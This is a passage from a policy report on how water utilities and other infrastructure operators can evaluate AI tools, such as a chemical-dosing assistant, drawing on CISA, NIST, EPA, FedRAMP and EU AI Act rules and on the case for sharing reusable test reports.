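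The EPA has accepted AI for one compliance task, finding lead pipes. A utility can inspect a random sample of its service lines and use a model to predict what the rest are made of, according to BlueConduit, which sells such modeling. This is a sensible place to start because people can check a prediction by digging up the pipe.

The Water Environment Federation's *Artificial Intelligence Position Statement* (2026) supports "human-in-the-loop controls" and calls for standards, but does not supply any. Other documents have AI in their titles but serve different purposes. The American Water Works Association's 2024 AI policy covers the association's own publications (AWWA (2024)), and its 2025 white paper covers data centers as water customers (AWWA (2025)). WaterISAC's *Responsible and Cautious AI Use Policy* (2026) applies to its own staff.

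The closest thing to operating guidance is a free guidebook on AI for potable reuse, the treatment of wastewater to make drinking water. Engineering companies and a research institute wrote it with federal money, and many of its principles also apply to ordinary treatment (Water Online (2026)). The Water Research Foundation expected to publish a general AI adoption framework for utilities in mid to late 2026.

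In its call for proposals, the foundation also cites the wrong NIST framework. It asks researchers to apply the core functions of NIST's AI framework but points them to a 2016 NIST page about a framework for the security of information systems. A plant operator can hardly be expected to tell the two apart if the sector's own research body can confuse them.

### Risk and resilience assessments

The 2018 law requires larger water systems to assess their risks and certify the assessments to the EPA every five years. The assessments must cover electronic, computer and automated systems, as well as how the utility uses and stores chemicals. An AI tool connected to the dosing pumps would seem to fall under both categories.

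However, the law deals with deliberate attacks and natural hazards. A utility would have to consider the risk of a hacker tampering with the tool, but arguably not the risk of the tool suggesting the wrong dose without any tampering. The grid security standards have a similar gap.

The five-year cycle is also slow for AI. For water systems serving between 3,301 and 49,999 people, the latest deadline was June 30, 2026, so a tool bought that autumn might not appear in an assessment until 2031. The EPA receives only the certification, not the assessment. It can penalize a utility that never made an assessment, and Water News Network's *EPA Warns Water Utilities Against Cyber Attacks* reports that the agency has increased inspections, but the certification doesn't include information about AI.

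The EPA could improve this cheaply by adding questions to its assessment templates about which AI tools influence treatment and how staff would manage without them. Because the templates are optional, this should avoid the legal objections that led the EPA to withdraw its 2023 memorandum. The change would still miss most of the 40,000 small utilities, for which the assessments are voluntary.

### The December 2025 principles

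The most relevant guidance a water utility can borrow is the four principles for AI in operational technology from CISA and its partners. WaterISAC told its members about them the day after they were published, in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025). The agencies credit BP, several technology companies and Australian infrastructure organizations with helping, but they don't credit any American water utility.

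**Understand AI.** The agencies' warning against using language models for safety decisions applies to water treatment, because their definition of safety includes systems that deliver chemicals. The agencies also want staff to learn to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses, and to know what to do when the output is wrong.

The agencies advise operators considering AI in operational technology to check whether an established technology would meet the need before they buy something newer and more complex. Operators who still want AI should ask whether it can run on site without a constant internet connection, and whether the vendor will train models on their data. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no permanent access to the plant's systems. They also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment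 unless a person is in the loop.

For governance and assurance, the agencies want senior leaders, engineers and cybersecurity staff to share responsibility for AI. Testing should start on separate equipment and move to the live plant only after enough tests succeed. The plant should have a threshold for going back to running without AI. Operators can also ask vendors what tests they have run. The agencies acknowledge that international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and they leave operators to choose the thresholds.

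People remain responsible for safety, so operators should list their AI components, record each one's inputs and outputs, set safe limits, and plan how to bypass the AI if it fails. The agencies consider it unsettled whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for operational technology, so a utility should not treat a language model's fluent explanation of a chemical dose as evidence that the dose is right.

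This is good advice, and much of it is more concrete than NIST's framework. But the agencies assume an organization with specialists. At a small utility, the leader, the engineer and the cybersecurity team may all be the same person, and there may be no separate equipment to test on.

### NIST's draft security guide

NIST's draft revision of its operational technology guide, SP 800-82r4, covers water and wastewater in its introduction to the different sectors. When NIST began the revision in January 2026, it considered adding guidance on AI and machine learning, according to ExecutiveGov. But the list of main updates that NIST published with the draft in September does not include AI.

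The listed changes concern conventional security, such as keeping an inventory of equipment, monitoring networks and protecting the functions that manage a system. They would help a utility control who can reach its dosing pumps, but not judge a suggested dose. NIST also worked with water utilities on a guide to secure remote access, which includes designs for organizations of different sizes. The guide may be more immediately useful to a small utility, because an AI vendor will often want a connection to the plant.

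### A tool that suggests chemical doses

A hypothetical utility with two plant operators supplies 2,500 people from a river. A vendor offers it a tool that reads the plant's sensors and suggests doses of a coagulant, which makes fine dirt clump together so that filters can catch it, and of chlorine, which kills germs. The tool also gives a short explanation, written by a language model that the vendor rents.

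The utility should start by asking whether it needs AI at all. If it treats 0.25 million gallons a day with 2 milligrams of chlorine per liter, it uses:

0.25 × 2 × 8.34 ≈ 4.2 pounds of chlorine a day

where 8.34 is the weight of a gallon of water in pounds. A conventional controller can adjust that amount as the flow changes. If AI saved 10% of the chlorine, the utility would use about 150 pounds less a year, worth perhaps a few hundred dollars. The case for AI is better with the coagulant, because the right dose depends on the river's temperature, chemistry and muddiness, which can all change in one storm.

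Next, the utility should ask the vendor which model chooses the dose. If the language model does, the tool goes against the agencies' warning about safety decisions, even if a person must approve each suggestion. The tool is easier to defend if a conventional predictive model chooses the dose and the language model only explains the choice. The utility would have to rely on the vendor's answer, since both versions could look the same on screen.

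| The utility can check | The utility has to trust others about |
|---|---|
| Whether a suggested coagulant dose clears its own water | How the tool did at other plants, and how similar their water was |
| Whether enough chlorine remains in the treated water | Whether a language model chooses the dose |
| Whether the pumps refuse a dose outside fixed limits | When the model changes, and what changed |
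| Whether staff can run the plant with the tool switched off | Who can see its operating data, and whether anyone trains a model on them |

Dosing is unusually easy to check. Plant operators already choose coagulant doses with jar tests, which take about an hour. They stir different doses into samples of river water and see which clears best. A chlorine test takes a few minutes. A bank, by contrast, may never learn whether it was right to close an alert.

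Fixed limits on the pumps would stop the worst errors but not all of them. Suppose the pumps accept only chlorine doses between 1.5 and 3 milligrams per liter. Disinfection depends on the chlorine concentration that remains in the water multiplied by the contact time. A dose of 2 might leave 1 milligram per liter, which over 40 minutes gives a value of 40. If the tool cut the dose to 1.8, leaving 0.8, the value would fall to 32. That might be enough in summer, but chlorine works more slowly in cold water, so a winter day might require 36. The dose would then be too low even though it was within the pumps' limits. A simple spreadsheet could catch this error, and the utility should use one to check every dose the tool suggests.

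The utility could also try the tool without acting on its advice. For 90 days, staff would choose doses as usual and compare them with the tool's suggestions. If none of the 90 suggestions were dangerous, the formula used for the alarm assistant would show with 95% confidence only that the tool's rate of dangerous suggestions is below about 3.3%, which could still mean 12 a year. The utility would most need help when storms muddy the river. If that happened on just five of the 90 days, five good suggestions would rule out only failure rates above 45% in those conditions.

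### Who could test on the utility's behalf

A small utility could get free outside help, but mostly with cybersecurity. The EPA offers free cybersecurity assessments, according to WaterWorld's *EPA addresses hundreds of cybersecurity vulnerabilities at U.S. water systems in 2025*. An assessor might find that the dosing controller was open to the internet, but would not normally check the doses. CISA's help may shrink, because the administration has proposed cutting the agency's budget for work with utilities and other partners by about 65% (Legis1, 2026).

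In April 2026 the EPA announced $30 million for technical assistance and training, mainly for small water systems, according to Water Finance & Management. Some of this money could pay for an engineer to visit several utilities and compare an AI tool's suggestions with jar tests at each. Nothing suggests that the EPA plans this, but it would suit the program and require no new rule.

State drinking-water agencies have engineers and legal power over treatment, so they could ask for such tests before a utility relies on a tool. They would need staff who understand AI, and different states might reach different conclusions. The Department of Energy's testbeds are for energy companies, and the EPA has no equivalent.

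The Water Research Foundation's study will test whether AI applications transfer between utilities. Researchers will repeat four uses of generative AI at two more utilities each, and one use of an AI agent at one more utility. The foundation will pay up to $200,000, which is at most about $22,000 for each of the nine trials. Proposals were due in May 2026 and the work should take 15 months, so final results are unlikely before autumn 2027. The foundation suggested uses such as customer service and reporting, so the study may not cover dosing.

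Small water utilities already rely on outside testing. Independent laboratories certify treatment chemicals and pipes, and most states require utilities to use certified ones, so a town of 2,500 doesn't have to analyze its own chlorine for impurities. A laboratory could also test a dosing tool, using recorded data from 50 plants that cover storms, cold water and broken sensors. Certification would work less well for software than for chlorine, because vendors can change software quickly and every river is different. The utility would still need its own jar tests, but it would have independent evidence of how the tool performs in a storm.

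## Duplicated evaluations and ways to reuse results

A laboratory that tested a dosing tool for one town could share the results with every other town considering it. Otherwise, each buyer has to repeat the test or go without one, which is more likely at a small utility. Results could also be shared for the general-purpose models inside these tools, because banks, hospitals and utilities rent them from the same few developers. But some tests are useful only to the operator that ran them, and some are worth repeating.

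### Wasteful and useful repetition

Repeating an evaluation is wasteful when many buyers put the same questions to the same version of a model. If 50 hospitals each run a public medical benchmark on one version, the last of them learns almost nothing new. But it is useful for an independent laboratory to check a developer's own result, because developers can make mistakes or choose a flattering method. Repetition is also useful when the system around the model differs, since one hospital's nurses may catch errors that another's overlook.

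Suppose four sectors have 50 operators each, and the 200 operators rent five models between them. Developers update each model four times a year, and every operator tests both the model and its own system after each update.

| Tests per year | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level tests | 800 | 20 (one for each new version) |
| Independent checks of those tests | 0 | 40 (two for each new version) |
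| System-level tests | 800 | 800 |
| Total | 1,600 | 860 |

Sharing removes nearly half the tests but probably much less than half the cost, because system-level tests take up staff time. If a system-level test costs ten times as much as a model-level test, the total cost falls by only about 8%. Operators that now test nothing would benefit more. Few small utilities would ever run eight tests a year, so shared results would give most of them evidence they would otherwise lack.

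Operators can also pool tests that are similar but not identical. If ten utilities replay the same 300 alarms through the same assistant without a miss, they rule out only failure rates above 1 in 100. If each replays 300 different alarms, also without a miss, the 3,000 alarms together rule out rates above 1 in 1,000. This assumes that the ten setups are nearly the same and that the alarms are independent, but even rough pooling would give small utilities evidence that none of them could collect alone.

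### Evidence from overlapping cybersecurity rules

It is unclear whether anyone has measured how much AI evaluation is duplicated. The nearest case with federal figures is cybersecurity, where companies have complained for years about answering similar questions from several agencies.

GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), published in July, identified 117 federal regulations with cybersecurity requirements for private companies, issued by 37 agencies. Of these, 80 require companies to report something to the government: 48 cover incidents, 52 cover security plans or other technical information, and 25 cover reviews, audits or assessments. (Some require more than one.) The audits are the closest equivalent to AI evaluations. The counts for energy, finance and health are:

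| Sector | Regulations | Incident reports | Plans or technical information | Reviews, audits or assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 19 | 15 | 8 | 2 |
| Energy | 19 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Health | 17 | 4 | 12 | 8 |

GAO's table has no row for water. A water utility may still face state rules and the few federal rules that apply to every sector, but its main problem is too little evaluation.

GAO found the regulations by searching the federal code in December 2025 for terms such as "cyber incident reporting", then reading each one. It warns that it may have missed some and that another team might classify them differently. It also left out documents that a company must produce only when a regulator asks. Bank examiners get much of their evidence that way, so the figure of two for finance is probably a poor measure of how often banks must show someone an assessment.

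GAO calls the requirements "potentially duplicative", and its method can't support a much stronger claim. GAO counted the rules but didn't measure the hours companies spend on them, and no company is subject to all of them. For example, the 15 incident-reporting rules in finance come from eight agencies, but a typical bank answers to only some of these. Mondaq's *Cyber Regulatory Harmonization* cites an earlier DHS count, which found 45 incident-reporting requirements in effect at 22 agencies in 2023. GAO's count of 48 rules from 27 agencies is close to that, so the rough size of the overlap seems reliable.

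The other evidence comes from companies themselves. In 2023 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked the public about conflicting cybersecurity rules and received 86 responses. According to the office's *We Need to Harmonize Cybersecurity Regulations* (2024), the respondents came from 11 of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors and represented more than 15,000 businesses, states and other organizations. Respondents overwhelmingly saw inconsistent rules as a problem. But they chose to take part, and companies annoyed by the rules had the most reason to respond. GAO also held a panel with only seven industry representatives on September 17, 2025, according to OrangeSlices AI's *Cybersecurity Regulations*. Some of them told GAO that overlapping rules caused redundant work. HSToday reports that they also knew of federal agencies that had adopted other agencies' assessment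 tools.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because few federal rules require AI tests. For now, duplication would come mostly from buyers that each test the same model. It could come from regulators later if every agency wrote its own testing rule. The cybersecurity case suggests that reconciling such rules afterward is slow. A forum where regulators discussed consistency has not been active since late 2024. The national cyber strategy of March 2026 promised to streamline cybersecurity rules, but the administration had published no plan for doing so by July. Agreeing on the format of an AI test report before writing the AI rules would be much easier than reconciling them later.

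### Crosswalks, questionnaires and certificates

A **crosswalk** is a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. The financial sector's control objectives follow NIST's subcategories, so a bank can use one set of records for both. Crosswalks reduce paperwork, but they match topics, and two rules on the same topic can have different requirements. In 2020 GAO compared the cybersecurity requirements that four federal agencies set for states handling their data. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) reports that between 49% and 79% of each agency's requirements had details that conflicted with another's. For example, the agencies might all limit failed logins but set different limits. A crosswalk for AI would have the same weakness. If one regulator allowed staff to miss 3% of critical alarms and another allowed 1%, a result of 2% would pass the first rule and fail the second,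 although the crosswalk would show the two rules as equivalent.

With a **shared questionnaire**, a vendor answers one set of questions for all its customers. This helps small buyers most, because a vendor that would ignore a rural cooperative's own questions may already have the standard answers on file. The answers are still the vendor's claims. A vendor can easily say yes to "Have you tested the product for reliability?" but would find it harder to answer "How many critical alarms did version 4.2 miss, out of how many?" without a real test.

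**Certification** adds an outside body that checks the claims. The buyer has to find out what the certificate covers, because many cover a company's procedures and not its product. For example, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organization manages AI, so a certified vendor could still sell an inaccurate alarm assistant. The vendor also usually chooses and pays the certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient.

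Ideally regulators would accept each other's results, which the Office of the National Cyber Director's *Request for Information on Cyber Regulatory Harmonization* (2023) calls reciprocity. A bank and a hospital could then submit results from the same model-level test to different agencies. Each agency would need to trust the test, and would probably still want its own evidence about the system.

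### One assessment for many agencies

The federal government already reuses security assessments of cloud services through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). An assessor examines a service once, and any agency can rely on the results when deciding whether to use it. In September 2025 the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, said he wanted a "presumption of adequacy", meaning agencies would accept the work a company had already done to secure its product (Nextgov's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025)).

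FedRAMP was slow for most of its history. By mid-2024 it had authorized fewer than 350 services in ten years, and more than 75 others were waiting for review, according to FedRAMP (2025). An agency generally had to sponsor a service through the process, which was expensive. In a July 2024 comment that FedRAMP later quoted, an industry group complained that several agencies sponsored none of the services they used and relied on other departments' work.

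Those agencies were using the program as intended, but somebody has to go first. AI testing would have the same problem. If one utility pays for a thorough test of an alarm assistant and 49 others read the report for free, each utility would rather be one of the 49. The vendor could pay, though the test would then be somewhat less independent, or the utilities could split the cost through a trade association.

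FedRAMP has since become much faster. It completed 144 authorizations in fiscal year 2025 and cleared its backlog. A new process called 20x needs no sponsor. In its first pilot, FedRAMP asked companies for machine-readable evidence, checks by an outside assessor, and a way to keep reporting after approval. Yet none of the participants wanted to reuse existing assessments such as SOC 2, a common private audit of security controls, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. Perhaps the old reports did not contain the evidence the new process required. If so, a test report has to be in a reusable form from the start.

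FedRAMP's second pilot gave priority to AI products, and on October 29, 2026 a product from the AI company Perplexity received the first full certification at the Class C level, according to the compliance company Secureframe's *FedRAMP 20x*. But FedRAMP assesses only security. A certificate would be good evidence that a product protects a water utility's operating data, but not that it suggests the right dose of chlorine.

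### What a reusable test report must state

People who weren't involved in an AI test can reuse its report only if they can tell whether the results apply to their own system. The example below, for the alarm assistant, uses invented figures.

| Item | What the report might state | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact dated version and whose computers it ran on | A utility relies on results for a version it does not use |
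| Configuration | The instructions, tools, settings and safeguards | A utility without searchable maintenance notes gets far more errors |
| Task | Ranking critical alarms for staff, with no control of equipment | A buyer treats the result as proof of general reliability |
| Sample | 3,000 critical alarms from 600 storms at 12 utilities, all hidden from the vendor | Nobody can tell whether the test was hard or the vendor prepared for it |
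| Results | Two alarms ranked too low, both in storms with failed sensors | An average hides the conditions in which the assistant fails |
| Expiry | Any change to the model, instructions or tools, or 12 months | The report stays in use after the product has changed |

The report should also identify who ran the test and who paid for it. With two misses in 3,000 independent alarms, a reader could be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 475. If misses cluster within storms, that upper limit is higher, so the report has to give the number of storms as well as alarms.

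A utility that wants to reuse the report can compare each item with its own setup and test only what differs. If only the alarm codes differ, it could replay 300 of its own alarms instead of 3,000. That is too few to confirm an error rate of 1 in 475, but enough to reveal a serious drop in accuracy. In the earlier Stormbreaker example, the assistant ranked 8.5% of critical alarms too low at a neighboring utility, a rate that would produce about 25 errors in 300 alarms.

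Expiry is the hardest item to specify, because a model may change before the report on it is finished. Reusable reports work best for models that a vendor has agreed to keep fixed. A machine-readable report would let a utility's software check daily whether the model in use is still the tested version and warn staff if it isn't.

European law already requires some of this for high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV*, vendors will have to document a system's intended purpose, its version and how that relates to earlier ones, the relevant software versions, and how the system interacts with other hardware and software.

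### How the European Union divides the duties

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and high-risk uses, which roughly matches the division between model-level and system-level evaluation. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, notes that different companies can be responsible for the duties at each level.

Amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk uses, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They did not delay the duties of model developers, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains. The main dates are now:

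| Who | Main duties | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models | Document the model for authorities and inform companies that build on it | August 2, 2025, or August 2, 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Vendors and operators of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure | Vendors test and document the system; operators oversee and monitor its use | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |
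| Vendors and operators of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Much the same | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) |

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to give vendors enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, subject to protection for trade secrets. The Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum, which includes the model's size, its input and output formats, and information about its training data, but no test results. Test results go into separate documentation that authorities can request, with more detail for the models that pose the greatest risks. A European regulator can therefore obtain a developer's results, but the vendor may receive only a summary, and the utility has no direct claim to either. Developers of open-source models are exempt from both kinds of documentation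 unless the model is in that top risk category.

Vendors of high-risk systems will be in a stronger position. The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) add fines for breaking the rule that these vendors must have a written agreement with the supplier of any model they build on. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply with the law. American vendors have to bargain for the same terms.

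The high-risk category covers "safety components" in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. The law firm McCann FitzGerald calls the European Commission's draft test for this category "a narrow gateway" in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. In the Commission's draft examples, a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability is high-risk, but a system that warns a control center of a likely outage is not, because it is one precaution among several and staff decide what to do. A vendor could describe the alarm assistant as either kind of system. The amendments limit this freedom somewhat, since a system also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety.

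Vendors of high-risk infrastructure systems assess their own products, because the EU AI Act requires an outside assessor for few uses other than biometric identification. A utility that reused such an assessment would be relying on the vendor's judgment of its own product. National authorities can check the vendor later, even when the vendor also developed the model. The EU's AI Office supervises the model.

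This division would help with the faulty update described earlier, which made the model skip lines in long documents. The AI Office could demand the developer's test results, a power that US regulators of energy, water and health lack. But someone would still have to suspect that the model caused the water utility's missing step.

Systems on the market before the high-risk rules apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption means utilities don't have to replace working products, but it also rewards vendors for selling early and then avoiding improvements that would count as a significant change.

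The amendments also reduce repetition. A high-risk system that meets the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products will count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Commission can also waive AI Act requirements for some regulated products, such as medical devices, if other EU law protects people equally well. It has until August 2, 2027 to specify these cases. Both measures allow proof of compliance with another law to be reused, but they don't help a second utility reuse the first one's storm test.

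### The risk of a shared blind spot

If every sector relies on one test, a fault that the test misses can reach all of them at once. Suppose any good test has a 10% chance of missing a particular fault. The chances for four sectors depend on whether they share tests and whether they share results:

| Arrangement | At least one sector misses the fault | All four miss it |
|---|---|---|
| One shared test | 10% | 10% |
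| Four independent tests, results kept private | 34% | 0.01% |
| Four independent tests, results shared | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The objection is correct about the worst case, in which all four sectors miss the fault. This is a thousand times as likely with a shared test, and simultaneous failures are the most dangerous kind in infrastructure, because a water utility can cope with a bad model more easily if the power is on. However, if the sectors run separate tests and keep the results private, at least one of them is more likely to miss the fault. Most of the benefit of using different tests comes from sharing the results across sectors.

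In practice, tests are far from independent. If four sectors each run the same public benchmark, they pay for it four times and still miss the same problems. Using different questions, methods and testers reduces that risk. A single shared test would also give developers one target, so testers should keep the questions secret and replace some every year.

The R Street Institute (2024), a think tank that reviewed the 86 responses on cybersecurity rules, found that most of the organizations preferred rules for their own sector to one set for everyone. Sectors can have their own rules and still share the model-level test, as long as each adds its own cases, such as alarm logs for energy and discharge summaries for health. In the invented count, sharing left room for two independent checks of each new version. One laboratory could repeat the developer's test to check whether the developer had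 reported the result honestly, and the other could write its own questions to look for what that test had missed.
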